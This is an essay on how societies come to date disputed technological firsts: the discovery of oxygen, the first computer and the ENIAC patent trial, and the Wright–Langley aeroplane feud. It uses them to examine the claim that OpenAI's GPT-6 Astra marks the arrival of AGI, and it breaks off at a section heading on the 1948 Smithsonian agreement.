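# How Societies Date Disputed Technological Thresholds, and What This Means for AGI

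## What it means to date a technological threshold

A technological threshold is a point at which people say a technology has arrived or changed in kind, as with the first aeroplane or the first computer. People often agree that a threshold has been passed but disagree about when. Whoever controls the definition, the test or the official record usually sets the textbook date afterwards. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, president of the AI company OpenAI, applied this kind of retrospective dating to the present while introducing a new model, GPT-6 Astra. He invited reporters to imagine looking back in a couple of years and asking "when was it really that AGI was created?" The answer, as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, would be "about this time", and perhaps "about this model".

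Unlike a company announcing a speed record, which reports a measurement, Brockman made a prediction about what future historians will write, and nobody can check it yet. It could prove wrong even if Astra does everything OpenAI hopes, because later writers might settle on an earlier or later model. Brockman allowed for this in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, when he said that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

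Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a very wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people. The exact standard is disputed, and rival definitions give different dates. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which leaves open, among other things, which humans it means and how much work counts as "most". In their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan raise a deeper difficulty. They argue that whether AI outperforms people at most work is a fact about the world rather than about a system in a laboratory, because it depends on where people choose to use the system. No AI, however capable, can do a medical researcher's job if nobody lets it run large experiments on patients. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose builders could not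 doubt they had succeeded once it exploded, and conclude that people can identify AGI only in retrospect. If they are right, Brockman's appeal to hindsight is less evasive than it sounds.

### Four questions inside one

Asking when a technology arrived combines four questions: what happened, what counts as crossing the threshold, who crossed it first, and who has the authority to decide. The sociologist Michael Mulkay made a similar list for scientific discoveries. In his account, anyone who reaches a conclusion about a discovery has explicitly or implicitly decided whether there was one, what it was, who made it, when it took place, and when others recognised it.

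Much of what happened with Astra is on record: OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, and testers published its scores. People disagree about what counts as AGI. The standard they choose also affects who came first, because the first system to meet one standard may not be the first to meet another. When OpenAI released an earlier model, o3, in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen already thought it was AGI. No body has the authority to decide whether a system qualifies. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs one of the tests that Brockman cited, declined to call Astra AGI.

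Keeping the questions apart helps because they require different evidence. A log file or a dated photograph can show what happened, but not what ought to count as crossing the threshold.

### Why a real change may have no first moment

Ten thousand grains of sand in a pile make a heap. Taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap. Repeating that step 9,999 times leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for heap and traditionally credited to Eubulides of Miletus. It arises for any vague word, meaning one with borderline cases.

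Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in the argument. Epistemicists hold that the word "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover, so one particular grain does make the difference. Supervaluationists hold that ordinary usage allows the line to be drawn in many places. On their account, a statement is true if it is true for every permitted line, false if it is false for every permitted line, and otherwise neither. Neither camp denies that heaps exist, or that ten thousand grains differ from one.

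The supervaluationist treatment works fairly well for dates. Suppose that a technology improves steadily from 2020 to 2030, and that every reasonable way of drawing the line puts its arrival between 2024 and 2027. Then "it had arrived by 2028" is true, "it had arrived by 2023" is false, and "it arrived in 2025" is neither. "There was a first year" is also true, because every way of drawing the line yields a first year, even though no single year is the first on all of them. That may be why people feel sure that there must be a date even when they cannot find it. A historian can therefore be certain of the range even though there is no fact about the exact year.

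Brockman seems to accept that AGI is vague. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that Brockman described it as a "gray, fuzzy thing". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman had once expected one big moment but now thought that AGI had come in bits and pieces. The term is also ambiguous because, like "bank", it has several meanings. One speaker may mean a system that does most paid work, and another a system that learns new skills as a person does. Each meaning has its own range of dates, and the edges of that range would stay blurred even if everyone agreed on the meaning.

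### Who discovered oxygen, and when

Gradual change is only one reason a date may be missing. Thomas Kuhn found another in the history of chemistry. He described it in "Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries", a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and more fully in "The Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery", published in *Science* the same year.

Three chemists have a good claim to discovering oxygen. Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, was the first to prepare a fairly pure sample, but he published only after others had repeatedly announced the discovery. Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman, collected the gas given off by heated red oxide of mercury. In 1774 he took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided it was common air with less than its usual share of phlogiston, the substance chemists of the time believed burning bodies released.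 Antoine Lavoisier, in Paris, began his work after Priestley's experiments, perhaps on a hint from him. Early in 1775 Lavoisier reported that the gas was "air itself entire", only purer. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, a conclusion Priestley never accepted.

Kuhn tried the possible dates in turn. If discovering oxygen means having some in a jar, Priestley's impure sample gives him no special claim, since everyone who had ever bottled air had done the same. If it means knowing what the gas is, Priestley didn't know in either year, and Lavoisier didn't know in 1775. That leaves Lavoisier in 1777. But Lavoisier believed until he died that oxygen was an atomic "principle of acidity", which became a gas only by uniting with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists kept the principle of acidity until after 1810, and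 caloric lingered until the 1860s. Nobody wants to date the discovery that late, because oxygen had long been a standard chemical substance by then.

Kuhn argued that discovering a new kind of thing involves "recognizing both that something is and what it is", and that doing both takes time. Oxygen was discovered between 1774 and 1777 or shortly afterwards, and any exact date within that range is arbitrary. The range can be much narrower. Kuhn put the emergence of X-rays between 8 November and 28 December 1895. He thought a discovery could happen in an instant only when scientists already had all the relevant concepts, in which case the thing discovered is not of a new kind.

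The delay was longer because chemists relied on a standard test that worked for known gases but misled them about the new one. They measured the "goodness" of an air by shaking two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water and seeing how much gas remained. Common air left about one volume. The new gas left nearly the same, so Priestley and Lavoisier both took it for a form of air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost no gas left.

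Kuhn was writing about nature. Machines should be easier to date, because their builders know they are building something and often name it in advance. The date is clear if everyone has also agreed in advance what the name requires. AGI had a name long before there was a plausible candidate, but people never agreed on what it required, so observers of Astra can see that something is there and still dispute what it is.

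### Discovery as a status, and how disputes close

Kuhn still thought of discovery as something that happens to investigators, if slowly. The sociologist Augustine Brannigan went further in *The Social Basis of Scientific Discoveries* (1981). According to Wilson's *Science's Imagined Pasts* (2017), Brannigan's thesis was that discovery is an honorific label that people award after the event. His main case was Gregor Mendel. In the usual story, Mendel founded genetics in the 1860s, the world forgot his work, and biologists rediscovered it in 1900. Brannigan replied that Mendel was studying hybrids as a possible alternative to evolution, and that other researchers who studied hybrids cited him widely. In Brannigan's account, the standing of Mendel's experiments changed in 1900 because William Bateson and others found a new use for them. They believed that evolution proceeds by sudden leaps,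 and they used Mendel's work against rivals who believed in small continuous changes.

In *Scientific Discoveries and the End of Natural Philosophy*, the historian of science Simon Schaffer (1986) applies the idea to several cases from the late eighteenth century and describes discovery as a "retrospective label" that research communities attach to events they prize. On 13 March 1781 William Herschel saw Uranus and took it for a nebulous star or a comet. He continued to regard it as a comet until spring 1782. Pierre Lemonnier had already recorded it as a star six times in January 1769. Nevil Maskelyne was the first to use the word "planet", in April 1781, but was still unsure in November. Astronomers credited Herschel with the discovery, although he would not qualify under a rule that rewards the first sighting or one that rewards the first use of the right word.

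Schaffer also shows Lavoisier shaping the date of his own discovery. In February 1776 Lavoisier wrote in his notebook that the gas from mercury was Priestley's "dephlogisticated air". In 1783, with his priority under attack, he published an account that placed his discovery in the spring of 1775. A historian who relies on that account is using a date that an interested party chose eight years later.

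However, hindsight does not always produce a clear date. Wilson points out that Kuhn described textbook writers obscuring revolutions so that the past looks like steady accumulation, while Brannigan described the opposite habit, in which scientists play up the break and celebrate it as a discovery. Brockman's forecast depends on historians of AI marking a break, but they may instead describe gradual progress with no AGI moment.

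In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the word "closure" for the point at which such arguments stop because the groups that matter see the problem as solved, whether or not anyone has solved it. Closure can be rhetorical. An advertisement for the "Facile" bicycle promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. Closure can also come from redefining the problem. John Dunlop and his allies offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not regard vibration as a problem, most engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity, and the public laughed at how it looked. After a racing bicycle fitted with the tyre beat all its rivals on the track, cyclists and the public accepted it as a way to go faster, although nobody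 had persuaded them about vibration.

Pinch and Bijker argue that nothing made this outcome logically necessary. Someone could have objected that speed is not a bicycle's most important quality, or that a race track is a poor test of how a bicycle performs on the road. The end of a dispute therefore has its own date, which may fall long after the event and may owe little to the original argument.

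### What a label cannot change

A realist will object that all this concerns labels. Priestley's jar contained oxygen in 1774 whatever anyone called it, and Uranus was circling the Sun before Lemonnier observed it. According to Schaffer, Noretta Koertge tried to preserve definite answers by treating discoveries as true propositions. On her view, nobody needs to ask who discovered oxygen. Priestley discovered that heating the mercury compound produces a gas that supports combustion, and Lavoisier discovered that the compound decomposes and releases such a gas.

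Schaffer answers that the evidence does not support even these simple statements, since Lavoisier kept revising his account and chemists were still disputing what "supports combustion" meant. He is right that it is hard to establish who believed what, and when, but this does not refute the realist's main claim. If anything, Schaffer's own material supports it. Herschel reported that his comet was approaching, but the object was receding and lay beyond Saturn, and astronomers had to give up the report. Similarly, the air tyre won over the cyclists because it really was faster. Communities have some freedom to decide what status to give something, but the facts limit which decisions they can maintain.

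So the sociologists are persuasive about the words "first" and "discovered", and the realist is right about the gas. The same division applies to AI. What a model could do on a given day is a fact, even if nobody measured it well, and any danger the model poses comes from what it can do and how people use it. Whether AGI arrived that day depends partly on a later choice.

### What can move a date

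The definition, the test, the certifier and the consequences can each change a threshold's date, even if the events are the same. The definition does so most directly. The discovery of oxygen dates from about 1774 if isolating the gas is enough, and from about 1777 if the discoverer must recognise it as a distinct substance.

Whether a candidate meets a definition depends as much on the details of the test as on the definition's wording. Priestley's gas looked like ordinary air at one dose of nitric oxide and unlike any known gas at four times the dose. Similarly, Forlini reports that Astra scored 66% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, with the benchmark's standard harness (the set of tools around the model) and 99.9% with a more elaborate one. If the pass mark were 90%, the achievement would date to Astra's release with the elaborate harness and to some later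 model with the standard one.

A certifier is the person or body whose word makes a result official. Scheele produced oxygen early, but other chemists could not credit him because he had not published. Where no certifier is generally accepted, as with AGI, each party can name its own date, and several dates may circulate for years.

The consequences of crossing a threshold influence its definition, the test for it and the choice of certifier. Kuhn remarked that the priority dispute over oxygen would never have seemed so important if the gas had not been part of a revolution in chemistry. With a technology, a contract, law or safety rule can make money or legal duties depend on whether the threshold has been crossed. People who stand to gain or lose then have a reason to press for a looser or stricter definition, an easier or harder test, and a certifier who agrees with them.

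## How the definition decides the date: the first computer

Six machines built between 1941 and 1949 have a serious claim to be the first computer. Historians know roughly when each first worked, but they argue mainly about qualifiers such as "electronic" or "programmable", which determine which machine counts as first. The choice of qualifiers began to affect who owed money in the 1960s, when the American company Sperry Rand demanded royalties from the rest of the computer industry for a patent that it said covered the electronic computer. The lawsuit that followed ended in 1973 with a ruling on who had invented what, which people still dispute.

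### Six machines and five qualifiers

An electronic machine calculates with vacuum tubes or, later, transistors, which work much faster than gears or relays because they have no moving parts. A machine is programmable if users can change its sequence of operations without rebuilding it, and general-purpose if it can work on many kinds of problem. A stored-program machine keeps its instructions in fast memory along with its numbers, so it can fetch both at electronic speed. The last column of the table records whether people relied on the machine for everyday work.

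| Machine | First worked | Electronic | Programmable | General-purpose | Stored-program | In regular use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuse Z3 | 1941 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Atanasoff–Berry Computer (ABC) | 1942 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Colossus | 1943–44 | Yes | Yes, within limits | No | No | Yes |
| ENIAC | 1945–46 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manchester Baby | 1948 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
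| EDSAC | 1949 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Konrad Zuse's Z3, in Berlin, calculated with relays and read its instructions from punched film. John Atanasoff, a physicist at Iowa State College, and his student Clifford Berry designed the ABC only to solve sets of up to 29 simultaneous equations. British codebreakers used Colossus on enciphered German teleprinter messages. ENIAC, at the University of Pennsylvania, had about 18,000 vacuum tubes, and its users programmed it by plugging in cables and setting switches. The Manchester Baby was a small test machine, while EDSAC gave scientists at Cambridge a regular computing service.

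Adding the qualifiers one at a time moves the date of the first computer by eight years, without any disagreement about what happened. With no qualifiers, the first of the six machines is the Z3, in 1941. The first electronic one is the ABC, in 1942. The first that was both electronic and programmable is Colossus, and the first that was also general-purpose is ENIAC, at the end of 1945. Requiring a stored program moves the date to 1948, with the Baby, and requiring regular use moves it to 1949, with EDSAC.

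Including or omitting each of the five qualifiers gives 32 possible definitions. The Z3 comes first under 4 of them, Colossus under 5, ENIAC under 6, and the Baby and EDSAC under 8 each. The ABC comes first under only one, "electronic" with nothing added, so Atanasoff's claim depends heavily on a short definition. Some of the 32 overlap, since a stored-program machine is already programmable, so the counts don't measure merit.

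Some entries in the table are judgements too. The Z3 could not choose its next instruction based on an earlier result, so a historian who thinks a general-purpose machine must be able to do this will not count it as one. Operators could change the tests that Colossus ran, but only within narrow limits. If that falls short of programming, ENIAC becomes the first electronic programmable computer. The ABC's electronic arithmetic worked, but the equipment that recorded its intermediate results on cards never became reliable, and Atanasoff left for war work in 1942. In spring 1948, about two months before the Baby ran its first program, engineers altered ENIAC to run from instructions set on banks of switches. Anyone who counts those switches as memory must also count ENIAC as the first stored-program computer.

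### A patent on the whole industry

John Mauchly, a physicist, and J. Presper Eckert, an engineer, led the design of ENIAC at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering, under a contract with the US Army. They applied for a patent on 26 June 1947. The application later passed to Sperry Rand, and the Patent Office did not issue the patent until 4 February 1964. By then the computer industry was large, and Sperry Rand could seek royalties from it under a patent with a 17-year term, due to expire in 1981.

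The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota listed the sums involved in *Honeywell Inc. v. Sperry Rand Corp. and Illinois Scientific Developments, Inc* (1973). A Sperry Rand subsidiary that held the patent asked computer makers for 1.5% of their computers' selling price. Sperry Rand estimated that Honeywell would owe about $250 million over the life of the patent, then offered to accept $18.75 million plus an amount for past infringement. At the same rate, six other makers would together have owed about $149 million. IBM, which dominated the industry, had paid a total of $11.1 million for licences that covered much more than ENIAC. Privately, Sperry Rand thought it had less than a 50% chance of winning in court. Honeywell refused to pay, and the two sides sued each other on 26 May 1967.

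To justify charging for every computer, Sperry Rand described the subject of the patent as "the invention of the Automatic Electronic Digital Computer". That description includes "electronic" but leaves out "programmable" and "general-purpose", so it covers the ABC. The court held Sperry Rand to its own words. A narrower description would have excluded the ABC and might have cost Sperry Rand little, because the computers Honeywell sold were programmable. The court found that they would infringe several of the patent's claims about programming if those claims were valid. (A patent's claims are the numbered statements of exactly what it covers.)

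Sperry Rand also widened the definition of a "pulse", the electrical signal that ENIAC counted. In the 1947 application, a pulse lasted about two to five microseconds (millionths of a second). By 1961 Honeywell was selling a computer with pulses shorter than a quarter of a microsecond. In May 1963 Sperry Rand's lawyer amended the definition to cover any pulse of up to about five microseconds, which extended the claims to speeds that other companies had since achieved. The court ruled that every claim affected by the change was invalid.

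### What Mauchly saw in Iowa

Honeywell argued that Eckert and Mauchly had taken the basic idea from Atanasoff. The court found that Atanasoff had a working model of his main circuits by December 1939 and a full written description by August 1940. He met Mauchly at a scientific meeting in Philadelphia in December 1940 and invited him to Iowa. In June 1941 Mauchly stayed at Atanasoff's house for several days. He saw the unfinished machine, discussed it freely with Atanasoff and Berry, and read the description, but Atanasoff did not let him take a copy.

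Two of Mauchly's letters were particularly damaging to him. On 29 June 1941 he told a colleague that Atanasoff's machine was electronic and would solve sets of equations within minutes, and added, "My own computing devices use a different principle". On 30 September he asked Atanasoff whether he would object to a computer "which incorporates some of the features of your machine", and wondered whether the Moore School might one day build an "Atanasoff Calculator". Atanasoff answered that he wanted his ideas kept private until he had applied for a patent, which he never did.

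Both men testified, and the judge, Earl Larson, believed Atanasoff. Larson found that before the visit Mauchly had been interested in analogue devices, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, and had not conceived of an electronic digital computer. He concluded that Eckert and Mauchly "did not themselves first invent" such a machine but had derived it from Atanasoff.

The detailed findings are much less sweeping. The parties contested 17 of the patent's 148 claims, and for 16 of those Honeywell failed to show a match with anything in Atanasoff's work. Larson also accepted that Mauchly might honestly have believed ENIAC had nothing to do with the ABC. In September 1944 Mauchly had written that Atanasoff's machine was ingenious but partly mechanical, and "not by any means what I had in mind". Atanasoff saw ENIAC in October 1945 but did not say it contained anything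 of his until two decades later.

### One machine, seven dates

The ENIAC patent would have failed even if Mauchly had never gone to Iowa. American law barred a patent on anything that had been in public use in the United States for more than a year before the application. The critical date for ENIAC was therefore 26 June 1946, and the public-use question depended on whether the machine had passed from testing into use by then. The court's findings contain at least seven dates that could be given for ENIAC's arrival.

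| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 1944 | Two of ENIAC's arithmetic units, wired together as a small ENIAC, solve test equations |
| Mid-November 1945 | The complete machine begins to operate |
| 10 December 1945 | It starts its first real problem, for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory |
| 1 February 1946 | The Army demonstrates it to the press |
| 15 February 1946 | The Army and the university hold a formal dedication |
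| 25 July 1946 | The Army documents its formal acceptance |
| August 1946 | Sperry Rand's later date for the first working version of the invention |

Sperry Rand's preferred date for the invention depended on its opponent. In the early 1950s Eckert and Mauchly were contesting priority with an inventor at Bell Telephone Laboratories. An early date helped them, and they swore that the invention had worked by 10 December 1945. In 1956 and 1959 IBM asked the Patent Office to consider whether ENIAC had been in public use, and the early date now hurt the company's case because it fell before June 1946. Sperry Rand then argued that the invention had not reached working form until August 1946. Larson held the company to the earlier sworn statements, which Eckert and Mauchly had made nearer the events and before public use was a serious issue.

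The Los Alamos problem was a study of whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. According to Eckert, it was so secret that only he, an Army officer and the two visiting scientists knew its nature. The work still counted legally as public use, because people outside the inventors' control had used the finished machine for a practical purpose. "On sale" and "printed publication" also had special legal meanings. Larson found that ENIAC had been on sale before the critical date, partly because Eckert and Mauchly had shown it to potential customers. He also found that a mimeographed report by the mathematician John von Neumann, circulated from June 1945, was a publication that disclosed the invention's essentials.

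### What a patent court decides

Larson had to decide whether Sperry Rand could enforce one patent against one company, Honeywell. After a trial of more than 135 days, he ruled that it could not. His closing order (Larson, 1973) protected Honeywell and users of its products, but found for Sperry Rand on Honeywell's competition-law claims. Sperry Rand did not appeal. Iowa State University, which holds a collection of Honeywell's case files, dates the final judgment to April 1973, when Larson told the lawyers his main findings, but he signed it on 19 October.

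American law then gave a patent to the first person to invent something (since 2013 it has favoured the first inventor to file), so a patent case could closely resemble a historical inquiry into who came first. But a court has to follow rules of proof that a historian can ignore. Larson was inclined to think that ENIAC was a team effort and that engineers such as Arthur Burks and Kite Sharpless had made inventive contributions. But Honeywell had not matched those contributions to particular claims in the patent, so he found that the patent correctly named Eckert and Mauchly as the inventors. A historian could have credited the whole team. The same decision denies that Eckert and Mauchly were the first to invent the electronic digital computer, which is consistent with treating them as the inventors of ENIAC because who invented that machine is a separate question from who invented the first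 electronic digital computer.

Courts can also disagree with each other. In 1962 a federal judge in New York, Archie Dawson, found that ENIAC was not in public use before the critical date and ordered the Patent Office to issue the patent. The Minnesota court later called that result clearly incorrect. It explained that Sperry Rand's opponent, Bell Telephone Laboratories, had already agreed to exchange patent licences with Sperry Rand and had nothing to gain by winning. The trial lasted one day, and no witness appeared in person.

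### How secrecy moves dates

Dawson also lacked evidence that was still secret. In December 1961 one of Sperry Rand's lawyers asked the US Atomic Energy Commission to confirm that the Los Alamos problem had been a simplified exercise whose results had not been used. Officials read the classified reports, replied that the work had been substantial, successful and useful, and offered a sworn statement saying so. The lawyer answered that the statement "might not be too helpful", and the court found that Sperry Rand told neither Bell nor Dawson about the offer. At the later trial, scientists who had taken part in the work, including Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam, testified. The court then dated ENIAC's first use to December 1945. Larson nevertheless found that Honeywell had not proved deliberate fraud on the Patent Office.

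Colossus was hidden for much longer, because the British government kept it secret and released the first photographs only in 1975. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office, built it for the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, who were using it by February 1944. Ten were in service by the end of the war. Until the photographs were released, historians could reasonably call ENIAC the first programmable electronic computer. After the release, the date of the first such computer moved back by almost two years.

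Larson heard evidence about calculating machines going back to Charles Babbage in the nineteenth century, but he ruled two years before those photographs appeared. Knowledge of Colossus would change any general history of the computer, but it would probably not have changed the verdict, because the legal question was about public use in the United States, and Colossus was a secret machine in England.

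Secrecy can make a technology seem to have arrived later than it did. Discovering a hidden machine can only move the known arrival date earlier, so the first known example of any technology gives the latest date it could have arrived.

### Atanasoff's defenders and ENIAC's

The institutions with the most at stake still describe the case in ways that suit them. Iowa State University's *Patent/Court Case* presents Larson's decision as about Atanasoff "as inventor of the first electronic digital computer". The University of Pennsylvania Archives call ENIAC "the first digital computer", which is wrong if taken literally, since the earlier Z3 was also digital. Outsiders drop qualifiers too. The IEEE Computer Society's *Earl R. Larson*, a short profile of the judge, quotes his key sentence without the word "digital", which would credit Atanasoff with all electronic computers, including analogue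 ones.

Atanasoff's defenders have a good case on the origin of the idea. He was doing digital arithmetic with vacuum tubes in 1939, Mauchly studied his machine before work on ENIAC began, and Mauchly's letters show that he considered borrowing from it. Burks, who had helped design ENIAC, took this side with his wife Alice in their book *The First Electronic Computer* (1988). Eckert and Mauchly also held a separate patent on "regenerative memory", which preserves data by constantly rewriting it. In a less famous part of the judgment, the court found that this too derived from Atanasoff.

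Defenders of Eckert and Mauchly reply that an idea for one component is not a computer. The ABC solved one type of problem and never went into regular service, whereas ENIAC could be set up to solve many types and was doing important work within weeks of its completion. The ABC also added binary numbers and stored them on a rotating drum, while ENIAC counted in decimal with electronic counters. These large design differences fit Honeywell's failure to match 16 of the 17 contested claims to Atanasoff's work.

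Given the letters, it is hard to deny that Atanasoff showed Mauchly how vacuum tubes could do digital arithmetic. But the letters do not show that ENIAC was an enlarged ABC, and the evidence about the claims suggests it was not.

### What a definition can settle

Once people agree on the qualifiers and the facts, the table shows which computer was first. Anyone who accepts the qualifiers "electronic and programmable" and still names the ABC has made a mistake. Agreeing on the qualifiers could end much of the quarrel between Iowa and Pennsylvania, since neither side thinks that the ABC was programmable or that ENIAC came before it.

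The facts do not determine which features a machine must have to count as a "computer". In 1941 the word usually meant a person who did calculations. The stored-program idea spread through von Neumann's report of June 1945, which went to Cambridge, where EDSAC was later built, and elsewhere. By the time of the report, the Z3, the ABC and Colossus had all run, and ENIAC's design had been fixed for months. Historians who require a stored program apply a standard that became natural only because nearly all later computers met it. That standard is sensible for tracing the ancestry of modern machines, but less useful for judging what Zuse or Atanasoff achieved, because few people had thought to want a stored program when they built their machines.

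A definition also cannot settle how much Mauchly learned in Iowa. That depends on what he already knew, what Atanasoff showed him and what he later used, and the answer would not change if everyone agreed to call the ABC a calculator rather than a computer.

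## How interested institutions keep the record: the first aeroplane

Unlike the judge in the ENIAC case, the Smithsonian Institution, which runs the national museums of the United States, had a large stake in who got the credit. Its head had tried to build the first aeroplane and failed. From 1914 the Smithsonian claimed that his machine could have flown before the Wright brothers' did, and it did not fully withdraw the claim until 1942. Since 1948 it has held the Wrights' aeroplane under a contract that penalises it for recognising anyone earlier.

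### Two machines in 1903

Samuel Langley, an astronomer, became head of the Smithsonian, a post called secretary, in 1887. In 1896 he flew unmanned steam-powered models for distances of up to about 4,200 feet, and two years later the War Department gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a man. His assistant Charles Manly twice tried to fly this machine, the Aerodrome, from a catapult on a houseboat on the Potomac. On 7 October 1903 it dropped straight into the water. On 8 December its rear wings folded up during the launch, and rescuers pulled Manly from the river. Langley blamed the launching gear both times and insisted that the machine was sound.

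On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four flights in their Flyer. The first covered 120 feet in 12 seconds, and the last covered 852 feet in 59 seconds against a wind of about 20 miles an hour. According to Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian*, the brothers saw these flights as one step towards a practical aeroplane, which they had by the end of 1905. They did not fly in public until 1908.

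The Smithsonian never denied that the Wrights flew first. It argued about what Langley's machine could have done.

### The trials of 1914

The Wrights' patent covered a way of controlling an aeroplane, and American courts read it broadly. In January 1914 a federal appeals court described the brothers as pioneers and ruled that Glenn Curtiss, a rival manufacturer, had infringed the patent. Nick Engler explains in *Politically Incorrect* that Curtiss's lawyer wanted to find an earlier aeroplane with working controls, because it could undermine the patent's broad claims. Charles Walcott, Langley's successor at the Smithsonian, had other motives. He had helped Langley get the War Department's money, he wanted to restore his friend's reputation, and he hoped Congress would pay for an aeronautical laboratory under the Smithsonian's control.

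The Smithsonian paid Curtiss $2,000 to rebuild and fly the Aerodrome. Its official observer, Albert Zahm, had been an expert witness for Curtiss in the patent case. On 28 May 1914 Curtiss got the machine off Keuka Lake, near Hammondsport, New York, for about 150 feet. None of his hops with Langley's engine that spring lasted more than about five seconds. His team later flew much further, but with a modern 80-horsepower engine.

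Zahm reported that the Aerodrome had shown it could fly "with its original structure and power". Another Smithsonian official wrote that it had flown "without modification". Orville Wright eventually drew up a 35-point comparison of the 1903 and 1914 machines, which the Smithsonian accepted as accurate. Charles Abbot, in *The 1914 Tests Of The Langley "Aerodrome"*, printed it in full. These are the main changes:

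| Part | 1903 | 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Wing curvature | 1 in 12 | 1 in 18 |
| Wing ribs | Hollow | Mostly solid laminated wood |
| Central wing spar | Single spar | Spar reinforced from below |
| Posts under the wings for the bracing wires | One for each pair of wings | Four for each pair, set more than two feet further back |
| Sideways balance | Upward angle of the wings only | The same angle, plus a movable rudder and tail |
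| Pilot's controls | Small hand wheels | Curtiss's own control system |
| Engine fittings | Dry batteries and a primitive carburettor | Magneto and a car-type carburettor |
| Propellers | Langley's design | Langley's, reshaped |
| Launch | Catapult | Floats on water |
| Weight with pilot | 850 pounds | 1,170 pounds |

The floats let the pilot land safely, which Langley's design did not. Curtiss's team also reshaped the propellers in the style of early Wright blades, and Zahm stated in an affidavit that the movable rudder and tail together worked on the same principle as the Wrights' control system. So Curtiss was challenging the Wrights' patent with a machine that used the patented principle.

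### Why the rerun proved so little

A rerun shows what the original machine could do only if nothing important has changed, or if every change made the task harder. Walcott's defenders relied on the second possibility. When critics attacked the Smithsonian's claim in 1925, Walcott asked Joseph Ames, a physicist, and David Taylor, a retired admiral, to review it. *The Relations Between the Smithsonian Institution and the Wright Brothers* (Abbot, 1928) reprints their report. They pointed out that the 1914 machine was about 40% heavier than the original and that its old engine gave less power than it had in 1903. They reasoned that if the machine could leave the water under those handicaps, the lighter original must have had enough power to fly.

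This argument is fair about the engine but incomplete, because Curtiss had also changed the propellers and the wings, and a five-second hop does not show that a machine can stay up. Abbot himself conceded that nobody could ever know the combined effect of the changes.

The argument is weakest on the strength of the wings, which had collapsed in December 1903 and which Curtiss then reinforced. A reinforced wing might hold even if the original was too weak, so its success does not show whether the original was strong enough. Ames and Taylor admitted that the added strength left this question open. They relied partly on a test in which a wing held 260 pounds of sand, more than its share of the original machine's weight, which was about 207 pounds. But a pile of sand does not twist a flexible wing as moving air does. In 2004 Lorenzo Auriti and James DeLaurier, of the University of Toronto, tested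 models of the wings in a wind tunnel and concluded that the structure could not bear the launch loads of 1903.

Curtiss's team came closest to a useful test in June 1915, when they replaced one of the new rear supports with something like Langley's original post and the rear wings collapsed again. The machine still differed from the original in many other ways, so the test was not conclusive, but the 1903 Aerodrome probably could not have flown.

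Hindsight also helped Curtiss. After eleven years of other people's flights, he knew which parts of the old design were likely to fail. Hindsight would cause the same problem if someone reran an old AI model with newer tools and then backdated AGI to the model's release.

### The word "capable"

In January 1918 the Smithsonian exhibited the Aerodrome, restored as nearly as possible to its 1903 form, with a label that only named it. It later replaced that label with one calling the Aerodrome the first man-carrying aeroplane "capable of sustained free flight". "Capable" is a qualifier, like "electronic" in the dispute over the first computer, but a machine can meet it without having flown. The Smithsonian could agree that the Wrights flew first and still put Langley ahead of them, because he had finished his machine earlier.

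In April 1925 Orville Wright, whose brother Wilbur had died in 1912, announced that he would send the Flyer to England unless the Smithsonian changed its position. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* recounts that he also asked William Howard Taft, chief justice of the United States and chancellor of the Smithsonian, to set up an impartial inquiry, but that Taft declined. Walcott instead turned to Ames and Taylor, who both sat on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. Walcott led the committee, although Orville was also a member. Ames and Taylor apparently never received a full list of the changes to the Aerodrome. After they backed the Smithsonian, it put up a new label that attributed the claim to "many competent to judge".

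Orville sent the Flyer to the Science Museum in London in 1928. That year Abbot, who had just succeeded Walcott, reduced the label on Langley's Aerodrome to a bare description, and the Smithsonian's governing board passed a resolution crediting the Wrights with the first successful flight. The board conceded nothing, because the resolution did not mention what the Aerodrome was capable of.

The two sides then disagreed about who should judge and what the question was. In 1934 Abbot proposed that the secretaries of war, the navy and commerce choose a committee. Orville refused because all three had official connections with the Smithsonian. Abbot also wanted the committee to consider all the evidence on whether the Aerodrome could have flown. Orville wanted only a published list of the changes and an admission that the Smithsonian's statements about 1914 were wrong. Orville's question was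 better because it could be answered from documents, whereas no committee could have established for certain what a wrecked machine might have done.

Abbot finally published a retraction on 24 October 1942, after Orville had approved the text. He regretted that the Smithsonian had employed Curtiss, and accepted that the 1914 flights did not justify its claims. He did not say that the Aerodrome was incapable of flight, and Orville had not required him to. In December 1943 Orville told the London museum that he would want the Flyer back after the war. Orville died in January 1948, and the Smithsonian put the Flyer on display on 17 December that year, 45 years after it flew.

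### What the 1948 agreement forbids

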